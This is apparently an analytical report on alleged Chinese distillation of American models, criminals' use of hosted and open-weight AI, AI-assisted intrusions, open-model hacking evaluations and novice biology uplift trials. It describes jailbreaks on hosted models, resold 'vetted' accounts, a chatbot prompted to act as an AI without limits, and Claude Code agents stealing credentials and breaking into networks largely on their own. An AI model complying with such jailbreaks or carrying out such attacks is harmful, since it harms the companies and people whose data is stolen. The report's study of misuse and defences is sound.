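The White House took up the complaint on 23 April. In a memo to federal agencies, its director of science and technology policy, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

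Anthropic made its largest accusation in June, in a letter seen by Reuters. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, made through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account, no more than a busy office worker might have.

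In July, within a week of Kimi K3 going on sale, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build it (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named all six firms in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies put the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

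The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, gathered the claims in an October report. The report's web companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude and describes Anthropic's counts as allegations that no independent party has verified.

### What the answers would cost

Suppose that each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure produced 2,000 tokens of output, and that the firms paid $15 per million tokens, the price Moonshot later charged for K3:

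16 million exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 32 billion tokens

32 billion tokens × $15 per million = $480,000

The table applies the same assumptions to each firm, including Alibaba.

| Firm | Exchanges with Claude | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | $4,500 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | $102,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | $390,000 |
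| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 57.6 billion | $864,000 |

Two thousand tokens per exchange may be too few. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, assumed 10,000 to 25,000, which gives 150 billion to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns. At $15 per million tokens, those would cost $2.3 million to $6 million.

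The first estimate also leaves out the cost of input tokens, which make up most of the bill for coding agents. The K3 coding sessions described earlier cost about 9 cents a turn at Moonshot's prices, including input, and 16 million such turns would cost $1.4 million. But the agencies report that the firms saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

Even $6 million is little compared with the cost of training a leading model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, puts such training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. If a run costs $300 million, the answers add 0.2% to 2% to that cost.

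The quantity is large for fine-tuning, however. CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens in all, and says the February total, even divided among three firms, would exceed this "by orders of magnitude". A third of Lambert's range is only 8 to 21 times as much, and the firms did not take equal shares. DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges, or under 4 billion tokens at Lambert's highest figure. Lambert expected so little data to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. But OpenAI's complaint concerned its own models, so Claude's logs don't show how much DeepSeek took altogether.

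### Turning answers into a model

Training on the answers once would also be cheap. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so training on 32 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10²² operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the job would take about 14,000 chip-hours and cost $62,000 at Nebius's rate. Two hundred chips could finish it in three days.

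Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is useful only to a firm that already has a strong base model and can keep improving it afterwards. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes this fine-tuning as the start of a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running reinforcement learning. Most of the compute for reinforcement learning goes to the student's own attempts, which a teacher's answers cannot replace.

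The agencies and CNAS also describe using a stronger model to clean training data, invent new tasks or grade a student model's attempts. Grading matters most when success is hard to check, as when a model translates a large program into another programming language. Lambert doubts that Chinese firms could afford to grade with a model as expensive as Fable, or that it would help much, because such grading is unreliable.

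Distillation also requires skilled researchers. Fifty of them at an assumed $200,000 a year each would cost $10 million, about twenty times the first estimate of $480,000 for the tokens. Lambert reports that answers from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model than the strongest one available. Somebody without engineers could spend the same amount on tokens and still not have a useful model.

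Firms that do have engineers can use chips they do not own by buying a model's answers. The American company runs the teacher model on its own hardware, and the Chinese firm saves its scarce chips for other work. Lambert points out that getting into a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. American academics legally use other people's chips in much the same way. The team behind Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute, used research credits to generate training data on machines it could not have afforded to buy.

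### How much distillation explains

The NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six firms' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how hard the firms tried but are weak evidence of how much their models improved.

CNAS makes a better argument, that these are capable firms in a fiercely competitive market and distilling would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't worthwhile. They probably do find it worthwhile, but distillation that costs about a million dollars doesn't need to contribute much to be worthwhile, particularly for a firm that spends many times that on chips.

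Anthropic argues that the Chinese firms' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. It concludes that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports, a policy it has long supported. The calculations above suggest that buying the answers takes no chips and one round of training on them takes relatively few. Training the base model and doing reinforcement learning take many more. Export controls therefore limit what a firm can do with the answers, but also give it a stronger reason to collect them.

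The timing fits the agencies' account poorly. SCSP reproduces Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 tests. It puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. So most of the narrowing happened before late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began, and the gap grew in 2025, as more firms allegedly joined in. Distillation may still have kept it from growing further. SCSP warns that a closing gap does not show what closed it, and credits Chinese firms with real engineering gains.

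A proper test of distillation's effect would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the base models nor the data, and CNAS points out that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full scale. Comparing test scores doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because coding skill is easier to distil or because the firms focused their limited compute on skills that customers pay for.

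Epoch AI tried a different approach, using the financial accounts that MiniMax and Z.AI published when they went public. A firm that learns from a leader should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax's spending fitted this pattern and Z.AI's did not, but said three companies were too few to support a conclusion.

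Other explanations for the firms' progress include access to chips. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%. But Chinese firms have rented chips abroad, and a senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled ones. Chinese-made chips probably explain less of the progress. Epoch AI believes that Chinese developers often use them for inference but rarely to pretrain large models.

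Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a firm moves into an area where it is weak, such as research-level physics, and that its importance is falling as reinforcement learning makes up more of training. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. Answers from Claude and GPT probably saved the Chinese firms months of work on particular skills, especially coding with agents, but there is little public evidence that they account for most of what the firms' models can do.

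### Teachers that came out after their students

The advisory's strongest claim about DeepSeek is hard to reconcile with the release dates of V3 and R1. It alleges that DeepSeek distilled data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train the two models, but DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Models on the list | First released |
|---|---|
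| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI release. At least eight of the twelve models came out after R1, and four of those came out after the middle of 2025, when the advisory's period ends.

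DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions. That would make part of the list plausible, but the list still would not explain the original R1, whose low cost caused alarm in Washington. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that figure is for the first V3, and hardly any of the listed models existed when DeepSeek trained it.

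Oddly, Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, a teacher model whose weights OpenAI gives away. Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without an account.

The agencies also state that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late for its outputs to have affected K3, though they could help later models. The agencies may have evidence they cannot publish, and Moonshot may have used some Fable answers in a late stage of training. But collecting the data doesn't show that it improved K3, and the advisory includes no measurements of any improvement.

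### Replies from China and Silicon Valley

A commentary from Fudan University treats the accusations as a pretext for new technology controls, and attributes them to American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. But CNAS quotes another Fudan researcher, Wang Xiang, as saying that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

Critics in the United States accused Anthropic of hypocrisy because American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Elon Musk said that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". But Musk admitted in court that his own company, xAI, had used OpenAI's outputs for training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

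Just Security replies that copyright holders can sue American companies in American courts, while the Chinese firms used thousands of fraudulent accounts and could pass what they learned to China's armed forces. These are reasons for the government to treat the two cases differently, though they do little to help an author whose book went into a training set.

Some American companies also worry about restrictions on distillation. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that defended distillation as an ordinary and essential technique. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the signatories wanted narrow rules against unlawful extraction rather than sweeping restrictions. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains models, and Hugging Face hosts the resulting models, so both would lose business if governments made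 distillation risky.

### What the defences cost honest customers

Distillation is hard to spot because each request can look ordinary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes that all the common extraction methods also have harmless uses. A university that wants thousands of worked solutions for a maths course sends much the same prompts as a firm building a training set.

The agencies advise providers to check customers' identities more strictly and to look for accounts that run around the clock or reach their limits as soon as they open. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also suggest giving suspected distillers responses with less reasoning or an inconsistent style, or sending them to a weaker model, without telling them.

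Measures against distillation will also affect honest customers. A small company that leaves a coding agent running overnight, for example, could easily match the pattern of a fraudulent account. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 22,500 fraudulent accounts and almost 50,000 honest ones. An honest customer whose account is closed can complain, but one who is quietly given a weaker model may just conclude that the model is bad at the work she needs done, or act on a wrong answer.

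Anthropic says its countermeasures will not degrade the service for legitimate customers, which would require a very accurate detector. It has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. Students and start-ups are also among the customers least able to buy chips if they lose their accounts.

Privacy is another obstacle. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon sees the requests but Anthropic may not, because Amazon promises not to share prompts or answers with the companies whose models it offers. CNAS therefore proposes that companies share technical signals, such as coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, rather than the prompts themselves. It also wants the government to confirm that this would not break competition or privacy law.

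Lambert doubts that any of this can stop distillation while developers sell access to their best models through APIs. A developer could offer its strongest model only inside its own apps, but every business that builds software on the API would lose access to it too. He expects no leading company to do this soon.

### Bills and sanctions

Existing law does not fit distillation well. Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy, told a Senate committee in April that the three American companies that had detected distillation regarded it as a breach of their terms of service (Toner, 2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation and that the Commerce Department does not treat API answers as a controlled item. Prosecutors have a more promising case over the fraudulent accounts. CNAS thinks these may amount to wire fraud or computer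 crime, though American courts can reach few of the people responsible.

According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a bill in Congress called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract results from American models. The government would then consider putting them on the Commerce Department's blacklist or imposing financial sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously on 22 April. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

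The blacklist alone might not stop an American company from selling its model's answers to a firm on it, so CNAS also wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate access through cloud services and APIs. Two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October. It would have the government's standards institute, NIST, work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Neither country's law clearly defines these attacks, a Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin, so a definition would be useful.

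Just Security proposes sanctions in stages, starting with the blacklist and ending with a block on nearly all dealings with the firms, to give them a reason to stop before the worst penalties. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry can't easily replace.

Sanctions might slow a firm's next model, but they cannot withdraw weights it has already published. Moonshot has released the weights of K3 and DeepSeek those of R1, and other developers can distil these models in turn without an American account. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the models they learned from. Gudibande and colleagues found that a student model can learn its teacher's refusals, but a training set of coding answers would contain few refusals.

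## What cybercriminals use

Most cybercriminals who use AI seem to use the same hosted products as everybody else, mainly ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes through stolen or resold accounts. For most of them, a hosted model is better and easier to use than a downloaded one, even though they could download a model that never refuses a request and run it with no provider to report them.

### Reading the forums

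The most complete evidence comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which keeps an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the archive for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting a model to write software from plain requests). They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and analysed 3,203 by hand. An update covers threads up to 10 July 2026.

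The researchers themselves used open weights to help choose which threads to read. They ran the smaller gpt-oss model on their own machines, so the posts never left their control. The job took four days. About 80% of the threads the model picked were relevant, but it almost always miscategorized them.

Forum members had mostly adopted mainstream products rather than tools made for crime. ChatGPT came up in more threads than any other product Hughes and colleagues counted, while WormGPT, a chatbot its seller advertised to criminals, never came up in more than about 25 at a time. The counts don't show how ChatGPT compares with open-weight models because the list of product names included none, so the researchers relied on the threads they read for that comparison.

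People who could already program gained the most. They asked chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine, usually about ordinary programming and often for their day jobs. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new security flaw. Beginners got code that didn't work, and they couldn't fix it. One forum member warned that without some knowledge of programming, "you won't know what part of the code broke".

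Beginners also had an easier option in the ready-made attack scripts that fill forums, which their authors sell or, once they work less well, give away. Other criminals rent out whole attacks as a service. Technical skill therefore matters less to most cybercrime than outsiders tend to assume, and a chatbot that supplies some of it doesn't change much. Finding customers, avoiding bans and turning the proceeds into cash are bigger obstacles.

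AI made more difference to fraud, where the product is text and pictures. Members used it to fill spam websites with articles, write to romance-scam victims and produce e-books, often earning no more than a few hundred dollars a week. Some complained that Google's AI summaries were taking visitors away from their websites, and romance scammers thought lonely people were turning to chatbots instead of them.

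In early 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers did. The effect on their income seems to have been small. In a common type of thread, someone announced a finished program and then complained that nobody would pay for it. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools.

### Why they don't all download a model

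Safeguards on hosted models gave forum members a reason to switch to models they could download. Jailbreaks for hosted models became harder to find after late 2024, and most worked for a few days or a week before the provider blocked them. Members then began to share jailbreaks for offline models, and these jailbreaks keep working. But members found the offline models slower and much less useful, and running them took powerful hardware.

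Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards work better than people tend to think. A determined person can get round them, but doing so every week, for thousands of requests, takes too much time to be worthwhile for a low-margin fraud.

The researchers' conclusion that AI has not transformed hacking depends partly on what they did not find in open forums, which anyone can join. They did not read the closed groups where more professional criminals talk. They argue that if AI had made hacking much easier, somebody would be selling guides and tools for it on the open forums, as happened with earlier innovations. The argument is reasonable, but one of their own results weakens it. Discussion of writing spam articles with AI peaked early and then declined, and they think this may be because the method worked and people no longer needed to ask about it.

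### Stolen accounts and repackaged models

Security companies also monitor these forums. They sell protection against the threats they describe, so their warnings deserve some skepticism. But several report that criminal AI products are less impressive than advertised, even though a more alarming conclusion would be better for their business.

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market made up mostly of existing models behind new interfaces. The original WormGPT closed in August 2023, but others now use its name. The copies Rapid7 describes share no code with the original and often just connect to a commercial model such as Grok or an open-weight one such as Mixtral, with instructions meant to get round its refusals. Hughes and colleagues reproduce a forum post in which the self-described developers of an unnamed criminal chatbot admitted that users could get the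 same or better answers from ChatGPT.

A leak let researchers examine a "hacker AI" service sold on the darknet. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*, a Russian news report on a study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The service ran an open-weight Mistral model that was instructed to act as an AI without limits and took its answers from public articles on security. The advertised virus generator did not exist.

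Rapid7 found that criminals at the cheap end of the market often relied on free tools or stolen access to legitimate services. Google's threat analysts saw sellers offering access to Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models at up to 97% off, sometimes with a free replacement if the provider closed the account, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which summarizes a *Financial Times* article. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a trade in accounts that AI companies reserve for vetted security teams, which give access to models that refuse fewer requests. The security company Bitsight monitored 16 forums from February to August 2026 and found a reseller offering Z.AI's GLM, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026).

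| Product | Advertised price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a WormGPT copy | $15 or $50 a month | ReliaQuest |
| Account meant for vetted security teams | $140, rising to $600 | ReliaQuest |
| API keys for several companies' models | 80% off the official price | ReliaQuest |
| Access to Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT | Up to 97% off | LB.ua |
| GLM through a reseller | $0.053 per million input tokens, against $1.12 officially | Help Net Security |

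Everything in the table is output access, including the open-weight GLM in the last row.

Buyers also have to trust criminals with their money and data. Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in 2026 in sellers who took money for Claude access they didn't have. A breach of one WormGPT service exposed the email addresses and payment data of about 19,000 users.

When criminals use stolen access, the account owner pays. Bitsight found a seller advertising a hacking tool that runs entirely on stolen API keys. The buyer sets a spending limit, and the owners of the keys pay for the attacks. The seller claimed more than 1,000 findings on 199 machines, a claim Bitsight could not check. A small firm that accidentally publishes its key could therefore receive a large bill even if nobody attacked its own systems.

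People who lack the skill to use AI can also hire specialists. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 2026 more forum members have been offering to hire or work with AI specialists. Other members were still asking how to set the tools up. Like Hughes and colleagues, Sophos found plenty of scepticism about AI, including among malware authors who feared it would take their work.

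### When Claude did most of the work

Anthropic's reports are more alarming. In August 2025 the company described a data extortion campaign and a separate case in which someone with little technical ability had sold ransomware made with Claude's help. That November it reported that state-backed spies had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against targets around the world. The agent broke into systems, stole passwords and made tactical decisions, and people stepped in only at a few key moments.

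The ransomware seller is the clearest case of a model helping someone do what they lacked the skill to do. The spies presumably had skilled staff already, so Claude mainly saved them labour. Hughes and colleagues point out that the spies' agents relied on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools, and cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate.

*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It reports that 67% of them had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network after breaking in, which is harder. But the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

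In the review, the least skilled people used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That is probably true to some extent, but the figures cover only the techniques people used with Claude, not how many attacks succeeded.

The rise in risk is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic included only accounts it knew enough about to assess. A company that gets better at investigating will find more serious cases even if criminals behave as before.

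Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes some successful attacks. Several involved people Anthropic suspected of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. One of them went through a software company to reach the data of about 200 of its customers.

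AI made these attacks fast. Attackers took about three hours to get from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data from more than 40 organisations in 34 hours. One attacker also stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain.

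Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The ShinyHunters cases only partly support this. One of the operators ran a pipeline across ten cloud servers and was building an online shop for stolen card data, which a novice couldn't easily do. But he also left his server's address and several passwords exposed, so he wasn't an expert either. The operators seem to be moderately skilled people doing work that used to need a team.

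Attackers also have to organise the model's work. Anthropic found that its higher-risk users stood out by building systems that let Claude carry an attack from one stage to the next with little help. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) describes a similar difference between attackers in serious cases, who gave coding agents detailed written instructions, and forum members, who mostly just typed requests.

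JadePuffer shows what can go wrong without that sort of care. The security company Sysdig says a single hacker used AI agents to automate most of this ransomware operation, including the negotiation with the victim. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, an analyst at another company noticed that the AI may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the attacker hadn't encrypted the data in a way that allowed its recovery. If so, the attacker couldn't have collected the ransom, and the victim would have gained nothing by paying it.

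Anthropic's cases and the Cambridge study by Hughes and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases and that they aren't typical misuse. The Cambridge study describes the ordinary forum member, who is mostly trying to make a little money from spam. In both sources, people who already had some relevant knowledge got the most out of the model.

### What a provider can see

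All of Anthropic's cases involve Claude because Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service. According to its notes on the data, it found the 832 accounts through automatic safeguards and its own investigators. Nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own machine in the same way. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes this point about biological misuse of Claude, which came to light partly because Anthropic oversees its own system.

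Differences in detection rates can badly distort a comparison of hosted and downloaded models. Suppose that 1,000 criminals use a hosted model and another 1,000 use downloaded ones. The provider catches 30% of the first group, and investigators find traces of a model in 2% of the attacks by the second. The public record would then contain 300 cases of hosted misuse and 20 of downloaded misuse, although the two were equally common.

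Some misuse of downloaded models becomes known because attackers leave servers exposed, forget to delete prompts from their malware, or talk on forums. But a victim's logs may show only that somebody broke in. Even an investigator who suspects AI may be unable to tell which model the attacker used or where it ran.

A long list of incidents involving Claude is weak evidence that criminals prefer it, and a short list involving GLM or DeepSeek is weak evidence that those models are safe. The forum studies are a better guide to preferences because researchers can see people discussing both kinds of model. Their weakness is that people post when they need something, so someone who runs her own model successfully has less reason to post than someone looking for a current jailbreak.

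A provider that sees misuse can also close the account, which isn't possible when the attacker runs a downloaded model. Anthropic closed the accounts in its September cases and shared what it had learned with the authorities and other companies where it thought that appropriate. Such responses can be slow, as the three weeks of attacks using a stolen key show.

### How well open models hack

The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI reported in July comes from two kinds of test. These tests show what criminals could do with open-weight models, but not whether they are doing it.

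The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. A technical person without security training could do eighteen of them, while eight required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

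The second test was the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5 and came out seven months before V4-Pro. Open models seem to be further behind on long attacks than on individual skills, though AISI calls this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

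Open models were much cheaper. The table compares the developers' own API prices for each open model and the closed model it matched on the short tasks.

| Models compared | One long attack (100 million tokens) | One short task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

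These prices matter to a security team with a small budget, which could test its own systems with DeepSeek V4-Pro for pennies a task. They matter less to criminals, who can buy access at a discount or use a stolen key and pay nothing. At 97% off, an $85 run on Claude would cost $2.55, and at the reseller's discount a GLM run would cost a little over $2.

In UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 later in July, the model reached step 17 of the 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

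An attacker who can keep trying may not mind a success rate of one in ten. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of attempts

After 14 attempts this reaches 77%. But the simulated network has no defenders, and failed attacks set off no alarms. On a real network, somebody would probably notice well before the fourteenth attempt. The attack also starts inside the network, so the model doesn't have to break in.

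K3 was much weaker at turning known flaws into working attacks. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, it never took full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found that closed models kept a clear advantage in long operations. But K3 solved part of a set of tests on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

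These comparisons overstate the help an ordinary customer would get from the closed American models, because the testers switched off those models' usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. UK AISI and CAISI first published their results four days before Moonshot released the weights, so they must have used a hosted copy. For the kind of help they tested, a hosted model that seldom refuses can be as useful to a criminal as a download, at least until its provider closes the account.

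Moonshot removed material on hacking from the training of K3.1 Pro to make the model less useful for hacking. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without such measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It still beat its predecessor, so its weights are more useful to an attacker than the older model's. Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim would still allow it to release much more capable weights as long as closed models are well ahead.

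### Signs of a move to open weights

Several companies think criminals are already switching to open-weight models. Bitsight found that mentions of GLM, DeepSeek and similar models rose sharply between February and August, and that skilled forum members in particular were moving to them. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums now rank models by how readily they comply with requests. ReliaQuest saw a growing preference for uncensored versions of older models such as Mistral and Qwen, which are less capable but don't change from week to week.

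Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* makes the strongest claim, that criminals now produce malicious code and phishing messages mostly on their own private systems, where defenders can't see them. Flashpoint found more than 22 million posts mentioning criminal AI tools, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026). But it is hard to see how anyone could measure the share of this work done on hidden systems, and Flashpoint has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells threat monitoring.

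Other evidence suggests that cybercriminals still favour hosted models. Jailbreaking was still the biggest AI topic on the forums Bitsight studied, and interest in it grew by about three quarters. The Russian company BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 underground posts about AI for *Dark AI* (2026) and found that over 77% concerned ways around the restrictions on public models. An analyst told Axios in July that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models require expertise and computing power. Forum members also took up Claude in large numbers in 2026.

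Most plausibly, skilled criminals are adding open-weight models to what they already use, while the unskilled mostly stay with accounts on hosted models. Self-hosting a model as large as K3 is expensive. Some groups avoid that cost by breaking into companies' cloud servers and installing their own models there. LB.ua reports that Google's analysts saw a Chinese espionage group do this. It solves the shortage of chips, but only for people who can break into a server and set up a large model unnoticed.

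Open weights can still reach unskilled criminals through a seller like the one behind the leaked Mistral service, and no AI company can cut off such a seller's supply.

In *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that cybercriminals usually innovate when they lose a source of income, and seldom because a new technology appears. By that reasoning, tighter safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT would push more criminals towards open weights than a better open model would. ReliaQuest thinks this shift would still help defenders, because criminals who leave the best hosted models end up with weaker ones. That benefit shrinks as open models catch up.

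## Biology trials with novices

Chips and engineers don't help someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Biology is a good test of how much this lack of domain knowledge matters, because a beginner can follow a model's advice for days before finding out that it was wrong. In 2025, two groups of researchers compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The novices had little or no experience of biological experiments. AI made them much better at answering questions on a computer but helped at most a little in the laboratory, where the results are uncertain.

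### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger study, run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Half came from biology-related fields. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

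Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus, such as handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells and assembling DNA. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff judging the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

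The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

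Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but this analysis was unplanned and can't rule out no effect.

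Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Heavier AI users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### Thirteen hours at a computer

The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), by SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, involved no laboratory work. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer computer task each, either with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

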